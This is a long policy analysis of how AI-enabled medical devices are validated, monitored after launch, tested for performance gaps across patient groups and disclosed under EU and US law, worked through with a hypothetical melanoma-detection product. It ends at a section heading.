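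Finally, the company needs a pass mark for specificity, because software that flagged every mole would have a sensitivity of 100%. If the lower limit for specificity has to exceed 75%, clearing 800 of 1,000 harmless lesions is enough, because the interval runs from about 77.4% to 82.4%.

### Testing in other places

In external validation, researchers test a finished model on patients from sites whose data were not used to train it. This can expose shortcuts that an internal test would miss, because training and test data from the same hospital often contain the same misleading clues. Petersen and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked poorly outside the site where it was trained, and a hip-fracture system that relied mainly on facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, almost regardless of what the X-ray showed. The best-known failure is probably the Epic sepsis model,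 an American hospital warning system that was much less accurate in independent tests than its developer had reported.

Researchers have also tested IDx-DR on patients with type 2 diabetes in the Dutch town of Hoorn. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, reports a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded the photographs by one European standard and 68% when they used an international one. The software and the patients were the same, but the two standards counted different patients as diseased, so a buyer who saw only one figure could badly misjudge the software. DermaSensor's detection rate also depended on whether severely atypical moles counted, so the melanoma company should report its results both with and without them.

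### Changes after launch

Even a well-validated product can become less accurate without any change to its code. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change. For example, a new phone might automatically smooth skin texture and remove details the melanoma software relies on. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer changes. If pathologists widened their definition of melanoma, some photographs the software had correctly left unflagged would now count as misses.

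A publicity campaign about skin cancer could also bring in many young people with harmless moles. Cancer would then be less common among the people examined, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) collects examples from hospitals. A prediction model used across the US veterans' health service produced more false positives over time, and a smaller share of its alarms were correct. In a long-term study of models that predict acute kidney injury, accuracy drifted unevenly, and updating the models improved it.

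### Stress tests and attacks

Developers can prepare for some of these changes by stress testing the software. They take photographs with known diagnoses, alter one thing at a time, such as the brightness, focus, file compression or phone, and record how often the result changes. For the melanoma software, they should also add surgical ink, rulers and hair. The company might require that no single alteration change the result for more than 2% of lesions.

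Babic and colleagues call the underlying property algorithmic stability, meaning that similar patients should get similar results. Computer scientists have a formal version, the Lipschitz property: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y). Here *f* is the software's score, *d* measures how different two inputs are, and *L* is a fixed number that limits how fast the score can change. Choosing *d* is difficult because two photographs can be almost identical pixel by pixel and still differ in the one dark spot that would worry a dermatologist, so the score should change a lot. Another limitation is that stress tests cover only problems that somebody thought of.

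Attackers look for problems that nobody anticipated. They may create an adversarial example, an image with changes too slight for people to notice but chosen to make the model give the wrong answer. They may also poison the training data by slipping in misleading examples. It is hard to see who would gain from altering one patient's mole photograph. Poisoning is a more realistic danger if the company retrains its model on photographs that practices upload, but ordinary attacks such as ransomware or the theft of photographs are more likely than either.

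Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table compares it with the MDR and with the special controls that the FDA wrote for retinal software when it authorised IDx-DR.

| | AI Act, Article 15 | MDR, Annex I | FDA special controls for retinal software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Appropriate", with the figures in the instructions | "Sufficient" for the intended purpose, with its limits stated | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, each with a confidence interval |
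| Consistency | Throughout the system's life | Repeatable and reliable results in the intended use | Data on how results vary with the user and the camera |
| Faults | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Reduction of the risks from a single fault | Measures to manage component failures and operator errors |
| Attacks | Measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality | Protection against unauthorised access | A process for finding and managing vulnerabilities |

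Article 15 adds most in the last row. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it names attacks on the model itself, which the MDR does not. When the FDA reviewed IDx-DR in 2018, it looked at confidentiality, data integrity, availability, denial-of-service attacks and malware, which any online service has to deal with. Since 2023, American law has also required makers of connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of each device's software components.

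None of the three texts includes a number, though the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for Article 15. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. There is still time to correct these shortcomings for medical devices before August 2028, though Article 15 may never apply to devices.

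### Updating a device that is already on sale

Software companies expect to improve their products after launch. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis which found that 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received software version updates. Device law traditionally calls for another review for each important change, such as a new 510(k) in the United States. The special controls for retinal software require a protocol that sets out in advance how large a change must be to need a new review.

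In June 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR after the manufacturer tested it on data from the 2017 trial instead of recruiting new patients. The manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to Innolitics. Reusing the data saves time and allows a direct comparison with the old version. But it provides weaker evidence than testing on new photographs, as the melanoma company did when it retested its check for blurred and dark images. Old photographs also can't be used to detect whether patients or cameras have changed since 2017.

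A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for future changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without another application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes. The melanoma company might ask to retrain its model on photographs from new phones and to adjust the brightness limit. It could not use the plan to add home users, because that would change the intended use.
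- A protocol for making them. This covers how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. Each new version might have to pass the 85% rule on 200 melanomas that the company has not used before, and to find as many as the old version on older phones. If it fails, practices keep the old version.
- An impact assessment. The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. For example, training on new phones could make the software worse on old ones.

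The idea is good because it fixes the pass mark before the company has a new version it wants to sell. But at 2% prevalence, every update would still require photographs of about 10,000 new lesions, so companies will probably propose smaller tests or ask to reuse old data. How much protection a plan offers depends largely on whether reviewers accept these proposals.

The EU has no full equivalent yet. Under the MDR, the notified body has to approve changes that could affect a device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The AI Act is more flexible about systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system does not require a new conformity assessment if the manufacturer described it in advance and the notified body assessed it. The Commission's device reform would introduce predetermined change control plans under the MDR as well. MedTech Europe strongly supports a clearer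 line between changes that need prior approval and those that don't. Its members would save money, but making a company wait months to correct a known fault isn't good for patients either.

### Monitoring without a diagnosis

After launch, the melanoma company would like to repeat its sensitivity calculation every few months, but it doesn't have the data. Most patients whose lesions the software flags see a dermatologist, and many have a biopsy, so the company can learn within weeks or months which flags were correct. Patients without a flag mostly go home, and if one of them has a melanoma, another doctor may diagnose it a year later and the company may never hear about it. Most harmless moles never get a definite diagnosis.

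Companies therefore tend to watch things they can count immediately, such as the share of lesions flagged, the share of photographs rejected and the distribution of scores. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to investigate, but they can stay almost constant while the software gets much worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions with 20 melanomas, the software had a sensitivity of 90% and flagged 214 lesions. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, it would miss five melanomas instead of two, but it would still flag 211 lesions. The share of flagged lesions that turned out to be cancer would fall from 8.4% to 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

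To detect such a fall, somebody has to check lesions that the software did not flag. In this example, two of the 786 unflagged lesions are melanomas, so a dermatologist would have to examine a random sample of about 3,900 unflagged lesions to find ten missed melanomas. The company could reduce that number by taking more of the sample from lesions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the calculation. It should still include some lesions with very low scores, since a model that has gone badly wrong may give melanomas very low scores.

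Where the law allows, the company could also link its records to a cancer registry. This would uncover many of the missed melanomas, but only after a year or more, and some may not have been recognisable when the doctor took the photograph. Meanwhile, the company can retest the software on a fixed set of photographs for every new version and every new phone operating system. This catches software faults quickly but can't detect a change in the patients.

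Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend deciding in advance the limits for such indicators, who must act when the software exceeds them, and what they should do, up to withdrawing the software. They admit there is little evidence yet that such monitoring reduces harm to patients. For the melanoma software, regular checks of unflagged lesions seem worth doing anyway, because no other method would reveal a serious loss of sensitivity within months.

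### Recalls

Researchers studying how AI-enabled devices perform after sale mostly have to rely on recalls and incident reports. Two recent studies counted recalls in the United States, where a recall can range from a corrected label to the removal of a product.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days on the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Those 60 devices had 182 recall events between them, and 43% of these came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Both studies are somewhat out of date.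 The FDA's list had 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, although some of those are new versions of the same product.

Both teams asked whether devices with less clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). In the newer study, Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The relationship was much weaker after they adjusted for other differences. Devices missing this information then had 1.39 times the risk of those with a study, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which is consistent with no effect.

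The type of product made a larger difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Many recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have been due to a faulty scanner part rather than the model. A link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

### Why incident reports miss model errors

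The FDA publishes the incident reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 cleared AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may have reported more conscientiously than others, and nobody knows how often people used each device, so the reports can't be used to calculate incident rates or identify the worst products.

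Many of the reports were also incomplete or misleading. None included the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The database included two deaths, both unrelated to the device according to the reports. In one injury report, a heart analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

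Even complete and honest reports wouldn't reveal most of the model's errors, because they describe one patient at a time. Babic and colleagues describe software that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the estimate is clearly wrong, but no single case would show this. Similarly, a general practitioner who learns that the software missed one melanoma can't tell whether it was among the 10% that the manufacturer said the software would miss.

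Often the doctor won't learn of it, or won't connect it with a photograph from the year before. Doctors who find a product useless tend to ignore it without telling anyone. Lee and colleagues would not have counted a correction that the manufacturer made in a routine update and did not label a recall. Researchers who look for AI incidents have to sort through the reports largely by hand, because the device naming system has no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

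The recall data suggest how much the reports leave out. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no entry they could match to the device in either MAUDE or the safety notices of 18 European countries.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance, including performance in different groups of patients. This would suit AI better than waiting for individual incidents. But a manufacturer can report a fall in sensitivity only if it has measured it. For the melanoma software, this would require practices and dermatologists to keep checking patients whom the software had cleared, and Babic and colleagues do not specify who would pay for those appointments.

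## Non-discrimination: testing performance across patient groups

The melanoma software passed its clinical study because it found 180 of 200 melanomas. Suppose it found 15 of the 20 melanomas in patients with darker skin and 165 of the 180 in patients with lighter skin. Its sensitivity would then be 75% for darker skin and 91.7% for lighter skin. The company can truthfully advertise 90%, since its pass mark applies only to the total. A doctor with a dark-skinned patient needs the lower figure, but it comes from only 20 cases, so the true sensitivity could be very different.

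### Who is in the data and how they got their diagnosis

The most familiar cause of a performance gap between patient groups is that the training data include too few patients from some groups. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so even a company that photographed every suspicious lesion in a city would probably have few examples from these patients. Their melanomas are also more likely to be on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. A model may therefore perform worse on darker skin partly because it performs worse on those body sites, and the company can find out only by breaking down its results by body site as well as by skin tone.

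More photographs don't help much if the diagnoses attached to them are wrong. In 2022 a Stanford team led by Roxana Daneshjou compared dermatologists' diagnoses from photographs with biopsy results and found that the dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin. AI developers often rely on dermatologists to label their images, so these errors can enter their data. A company can avoid this problem by accepting only laboratory diagnoses, but laboratories examine only the lesions that a doctor decided to remove. If doctors overlook more melanomas in dark skin, those melanomas will be missing from the data or, worse, will be counted as harmless.

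A model can also learn the wrong thing from labels that contain no errors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) shows this in a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The product predicted each patient's health care costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

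The product predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions only with actual costs would not have revealed the disparity. The researchers found it because they also had data on the patients' illnesses. When they tried a new target that combined health with cost, the disparity fell by 84%. The melanoma company would risk the same mistake if it trained its software to predict which lesions doctors had referred, because the software would learn to miss the kinds of lesions that doctors tend to miss.

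### Pulse oximeters and the FDA's limit on the gap

Sometimes the instrument itself is less accurate for some patients. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and some oximeters read too high in people with dark skin. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples in hospital patients. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which would reassure most doctors, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

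The FDA's current guidance dates from 2013 and recommends a study in which at least two participants, or 15% if that is more, have dark skin. The agency warned doctors and patients about the problem in February 2021, convened its advisory panel in 2022 and 2024, and issued a new draft in January 2025. That draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is far more demanding. Manufacturers would lower the blood oxygen of at least 150 healthy volunteers in a laboratory and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements. They would use a chart of ten shades to sort the volunteers into three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter in each. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument, and at least half of the darkest group would have to fall below a set value, so that a company could not fill that group with people who only just belong in it.

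The draft has a pass mark for the gap as well as for overall accuracy:

- The oximeter's typical error (the root mean square of the differences from the blood measurements) must be below 3 percentage points across all volunteers.
- The average error must differ by less than 3.5 points between any two skin-tone groups when blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.
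- The same limits apply when the analysts compare volunteers by measured skin colour at the sensor instead of by group.

The company has to show all three with statistical significance. It also has to keep incomplete readings in the analysis population and report how many there were.

These limits are not in force. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final oximeter guidance was only in the second tier of the priorities the FDA published on 1 October 2026. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues wrote in a JAMA journal that the draft was a great step forward but could have unintended negative consequences without refinement. They noted that the first reports of the problem were almost 40 years old. The draft exempts oximeters sold for sport or general wellness,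 according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, although a buyer may not notice the difference.

Most oximeters don't use machine learning, but their errors can end up in products that do. Sleep clinics, for example, often use oximeters to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnoea is. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a Mass General Brigham study in which scoring based on oxygen readings picked up roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. A model trained on those scores could reproduce them perfectly for every patient and still underestimate how severe the disease is in Black patients.

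### Four ways to measure a gap

Statisticians have proposed many definitions of fair performance. The table gives the four that matter most for diagnostic software, using A and B for two groups of patients and P for probability.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning for the melanoma software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity gap | P(flag, given melanoma, in A) − P(flag, given melanoma, in B) | How much more often it finds melanomas in one group |
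| Equalised odds | P(flag, given melanoma) is the same in A and B, and so is P(flag, given no melanoma) | It misses the same share of melanomas and flags the same share of harmless lesions in both groups |
| Equal predictive value | P(melanoma, given flag, in A) = P(melanoma, given flag, in B) | A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups |
| Calibration | P(melanoma, given score s) = s in both A and B, for every score s | Of the lesions with a score of 30%, 30 in 100 are melanomas in both groups |

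All four sound reasonable, but a product usually cannot satisfy them all. Suppose that the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in both groups, so it meets equalised odds, but that melanomas make up 10% of the lesions in group A and 2% in group B. The chance that a flag is right depends on this prevalence:

chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

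The software flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions in both patient groups. Among 1,000 lesions in group A, it flags 90 of the 100 melanomas and 90 of the 900 harmless lesions, so a flag is right 50% of the time. Among 1,000 in group B, it flags 18 of the 20 melanomas and 98 of the 980 harmless lesions, so a flag is right only about 15.5% of the time.

To make flags right half the time in group B too, without missing more melanomas, the company would have to cut the false alarms there from 98 to 18, which would raise the specificity to 98.2%. But the specificity would then differ between the groups, so the software would no longer meet equalised odds. It could meet equalised odds and have equally reliable flags in both groups only if melanoma were equally common in both or if it raised no false alarms at all.

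Calibration leads to a similar conflict. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Manish Raghavan and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that if a risk score is calibrated in both groups, patients with the disease cannot have the same average score in both groups while healthy patients do too. The exceptions are again equal prevalence and perfect prediction. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but as long as some remain and the disease is more common in one group, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept.

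For the melanoma software, the sensitivity gap probably deserves priority, because a missed melanoma does far more harm than a needless referral. The company can address unequal predictive values by telling doctors how likely a flag is to be right in each patient group. The priority might be different for a product whose flags led straight to a dangerous operation, because false alarms could then do as much harm as misses.

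The company has to count the photographs that the software rejected, whichever measure it chooses. In the earlier test of blurred and dark photographs, the software rejected half of the usable pictures of dark skin. If it also rejected 20 melanomas in darker skin before assessing the 20 reported here, it found 15 of 40, not 15 of 20.

### How many melanomas a subgroup needs

The 95% intervals, calculated with the same Wilson formula as before, are about 87% to 95% for lighter skin (165 of 180) and about 53% to 89% for darker skin (15 of 20). The software might therefore detect melanomas almost as well on darker skin as on lighter skin, or it might miss nearly half of those on darker skin. The results of DermaSensor's main study were similarly uncertain. In people with the three darkest skin types, the device flagged 10 of the 12 skin cancers of any kind, which gives an interval of about 55%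 to 95%.

The 16.7-point gap also has a confidence interval, which runs from about 2 to 39 points by Robert Newcombe's method of combining two Wilson intervals. The true gap could therefore be small enough that it would hardly matter to patients, or large enough to be a serious failure.

To plan a better study, the company can use a standard formula for the number of cases it needs, where *p* is the sensitivity it expects and *d* is the margin of error it will accept:

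n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points, the company would need 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025, or about 196, melanomas in darker skin. The original study had 200 melanomas in all. If 2% of the lesions in these patients were melanomas, the company would have to photograph about 9,800 lesions. Melanoma is rarer in dark skin, so the real number could be many times higher, such as 98,000 if one lesion in 500 were a melanoma.

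The company could measure the sensitivity with those 196 cases, but the software might still not pass. If the company applied its own rule to darker skin, which requires a lower confidence limit above 85%, the software would have to find at least 177 of the 196. The company would need about 277 melanomas in each of two groups to measure the gap in sensitivity between them to within five percentage points, if sensitivity is about 90% in both.

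The FDA could propose a maximum gap for oximeters partly because one healthy volunteer provides 20 or more readings in an afternoon, so 150 people are enough. A melanoma patient usually provides only one melanoma, so testing a device that detects melanoma takes more patients.

Each group gets smaller as the company divides patients by age, sex and body site as well as skin tone. A study may include only one or two melanomas in women over 70 with dark skin. Testing many groups also produces chance findings. If the company makes 20 comparisons in which there is no real difference, it should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% level. It should therefore decide before the study which groups matter most and recruit enough patients from those. For the rest, it should report the counts and say that it doesn't know how well the device performs.

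### Measured gaps in clinical AI

Daneshjou's team also tested three skin-disease algorithms on 656 photographs with biopsy results, chosen to include many patients with dark skin. All three performed worse on dark skin. One detected 69% of the malignant lesions in the two lightest skin types but only 23% in the two darkest. The algorithms are several years old and newer ones may be better, but a developer who tested only on the usual collections of pale skin would not have found this gap.

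In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models trained on large public collections wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, Black or on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. Researchers at Imperial College London replied that errors in the labels and other differences between the groups' data could produce the same pattern. Their objection applies to any comparison of performance across patient groups, because if the reference diagnoses are less accurate for one group, the measured gap may be larger or smaller than the real one.

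### Closing a gap can make software worse

The simplest way to give the melanoma software equal sensitivity would be to make it miss more melanomas in lighter skin. If the company raised the threshold for those patients until sensitivity fell to 75%, the software would find 135 of their 180 melanomas instead of 165. This would close the gap, but 30 more patients would have a missed cancer and patients with darker skin would be no better off.

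In 2022 Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods of making chest X-ray models fairer. The methods that equalised performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group. Those that aimed to improve results for the worst-served group did no better than balancing the training data.

Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticised this "levelling down" in 2023. They argued that equality has no value if it only takes something away from people, and that developers should instead guarantee every group a minimum level of performance. Supporters of a limit on the gap could reply that a minimum lets a company stop working on the disadvantaged group once it reaches that level, even while results for everyone else keep improving. That is fair, but the minimum seems the better main rule for a diagnostic test, because a dark-skinned patient gains when the software finds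 more melanomas in dark skin, not when it finds fewer in other people.

The company could also lower the threshold only for darker skin. This would find more melanomas in these patients, but it would also flag more harmless lesions and lead to more needless biopsies. Whether the patients would be better off depends on how many extra biopsies it takes to find each additional melanoma, which the company would have to estimate from very few cases.

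A correction need not make anyone worse off. When Daneshjou's team trained the skin algorithms further on its more diverse photographs, the performance gap between light and dark skin closed. But corrections may not work as well elsewhere. In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied AI for X-rays, skin images and eye scans. They found that developers could remove gaps within the data they had, but the corrected models often were not the fairest ones at other hospitals. The melanoma company should therefore test any correction on patients from practices that supplied none of its data.

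An AI system can improve diagnosis for every patient group and still widen the gap between groups. Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Suggestions from an AI system improved the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than 33%, but widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin among the primary care physicians. A regulator with a strict limit on the gap might reject that system, even though patients with dark skin would probably be diagnosed correctly more often with it.

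### What the law requires

Existing rules in the EU and the United States mostly require someone to check whether an AI-enabled device performs differently across patient groups, but no binding rule in either place sets a maximum difference.

| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | The manufacturer | Examine the data for bias and take measures against it | Applies to devices from August 2028, unless the device reform removes it |
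| FDA special controls for skin-lesion devices | The manufacturer | Report accuracy by risk factors such as age and skin type | Binding on that type of device |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | The manufacturer | Collect evidence on whether all relevant groups benefit similarly | Draft, and not binding even when final |
| Rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Health care providers and others with federal funding | Make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination | Binding |

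Article 10 requires the manufacturer to look for biases in its data that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The manufacturer must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The training and test data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is intended for.

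This duty is useful, but representative data can still include too few cases from a minority to measure performance well in that group. If a tenth of all melanomas in the intended population were in people with darker skin, a representative set of 200 melanomas would contain only 20 from that group, which is the melanoma company's problem. The company needs a test set that over-represents these patients. An assessor could argue that "sufficiently" covers this, but there is no harmonised standard to settle the point.

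### Permission to use sensitive data

A company can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. EU data protection law restricts the processing of special categories of data, including health data and data that reveal ethnic origin, so a developer might avoid recording skin tone and never find out about the performance gap. The AI Act originally let makers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to makers of other AI systems and to deployers. According to Recital 9, harmful biases can also arise from how deployers use a system. A general practice could therefore check whether the melanoma software rejects more photographs of its dark-skinned patients.

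The conditions, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allow the data to be used only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The user must limit the data's re-use, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document access, and keep it from other parties. The user must also record why the processing was strictly necessary, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The Commission had proposed only "necessary", but Parliament and the Council both insisted on "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

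The deletion rule could cause trouble once the company has corrected the gap, because it will want the same labelled photographs to check that the gap hasn't returned in the next version. The company could argue that detecting bias is a continuing task, but a cautious data protection officer might disagree.

The permission is already available, so the melanoma company can start looking for bias before 2028. But Article 10 requires only the makers of high-risk systems to look for it, and Article 4a explicitly creates no such obligation for deployers or the makers of other systems.

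### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham in England, offers more practical advice on data than Article 10. Its leaders included Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, who later chaired the British commission on AI regulation. More than 350 people from 58 countries took part, and the project published 29 recommendations in December 2024. Some are for people who compile health datasets, and the rest are for people who use them to develop or test AI.

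Dataset compilers should describe who is in the dataset, who is missing and why, and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. They should also disclose known limitations, including labels that may be less reliable for some patients. For instance, the melanoma company would want to know whether patients stated their own ethnicity or a receptionist guessed it.

Users should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance in their clinical setting, test the product in each group, and report where there is too little data to draw a conclusion. This suits the melanoma software well, because skin tone and body site matter more for it than for a model that reads blood tests. Under these recommendations, the company would have to publish the result of 15 out of 20, explain that it is very uncertain, and describe how it plans to address this. The recommendations would also have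 helped in the Obermeyer case, because anyone documenting what the cost data left out might have noticed that cost reflects access to care as well as illness.

The recommendations are voluntary and set no maximum gap in performance between patient groups. A developer could follow all of them and still sell software with a large gap, as long as they told buyers about it.

### American duties on manufacturers and users

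In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA wants manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", according to Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). An FDA reviewer could ask the melanoma company for the result in darker skin and object to the five misses, but neither side could cite a numerical threshold. The final version may come fairly soon, since Taylor reports that the FDA has moved it from its B-list to its top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

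Unusually, the rule under Section 1557 applies to organisations that use the software, not to its manufacturer. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. This includes any provider that takes payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people (DLA Piper, 2024). A May 2024 regulation prohibits these organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or the other protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

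This part of the regulation is still in force. On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the provisions that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, but the other provisions remain valid, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

According to the National Law Review, the government did not prescribe any particular measures for meeting the "reasonable efforts" standard, and one sign of a reasonable effort is that the organisation has some process for evaluating its tools, such as asking the developer or reading the medical literature. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* warns that the rule's effectiveness will depend on how officials interpret its undefined terms. A small practice could probably comply by asking the melanoma company for its results by skin tone,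 since it could not be expected to find 196 melanomas of its own.

The duty to identify tools also depends on a tool's inputs rather than its results. The product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital would have to examine it only because it used age and sex, although neither was the problem. The melanoma software uses only a photograph. A patient's lawyer might argue that a photograph of skin measures colour, but a practice could reply that the software has no such variable, so the duty does not apply.

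Trying to correct the gap could change this. If the company asked doctors to enter the patient's skin tone so that the software could use a lower threshold for darker skin, skin tone would clearly be an input. Practices would then have to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the corrected version, but might have no such duty for the version that finds fewer melanomas in dark skin. The general ban on discrimination would cover both versions, but a patient would have to discover the gap before complaining about it.

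## Transparency: what must be disclosed and what public files contain

The melanoma company knows that its software found only 15 of the 20 melanomas in darker skin. Its notified body can learn this from the study report. General practitioners will know it only if the company puts it in the instructions, and patients and the public may never hear of it. Under the 2019 guidelines, everyone concerned should learn what an AI system can and cannot do, but these groups receive very different amounts of information under device law.

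| Audience | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or assessor | The technical file, plus the training and test data from August 2028 unless the device reform removes this | The full application, including study reports |
| Clinician | Instructions for use, with the additions in Article 13 of the AI Act from August 2028 on the same condition | Labelling, with any figures that special controls require |
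| Patient | Nothing specific about software that a doctor uses | Nothing specific about software that a doctor uses |
| Public | A database entry, and a clinical summary for class III devices and implants | A summary by the FDA or the manufacturer, depending on the route |

### Instructions for doctors

The MDR requires instructions for use to state the device's intended purpose, its intended patients and users, its performance characteristics, the remaining risks and any warnings. It does not specify which performance figures to give. The company could print its overall sensitivity of 90% and leave out the result for darker skin, unless the notified body insisted on treating that result as a remaining risk.

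Article 13 of the AI Act is more demanding. A high-risk system has to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must cover:

- the accuracy that the manufacturer measured, and any known circumstances that could affect it;
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people;
- when appropriate, what input the system needs and relevant information about the training and test data;
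- the arrangements for human oversight, including anything that helps users interpret the output;
- changes that the manufacturer has planned in advance, necessary maintenance, and how to collect and read the logs.

It would be hard to argue that skin tone is irrelevant to software that reads photographs of skin, though "when appropriate" leaves room for dispute. The company would probably have to print its results for lighter and darker skin separately, and it should add that the result for darker skin is based on only 20 cases. This information would be more useful to a doctor with a dark-skinned patient than a long description of the neural network.

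American labelling can be just as specific where special controls require it, as they do for dermatologists' skin-lesion devices. For device types without such controls, how specific the labelling is depends largely on what the FDA's reviewer asks for.

### What patients learn

Patients with an implant get a card that identifies the device, but patients whose moles are assessed by the melanoma software get no equivalent, and neither the MDR nor the AI Act requires the doctor to mention the software. The AI Act requires some organisations to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, which do not include examining moles.

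EU data protection law might help patients find out how the software works. People are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is fully automated. The general practitioner decides on the referral, so this right doesn't seem to apply. However, in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A patient could try the same argument against a practice that referred exactly the people the software flagged.

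### What the public can look up in Europe

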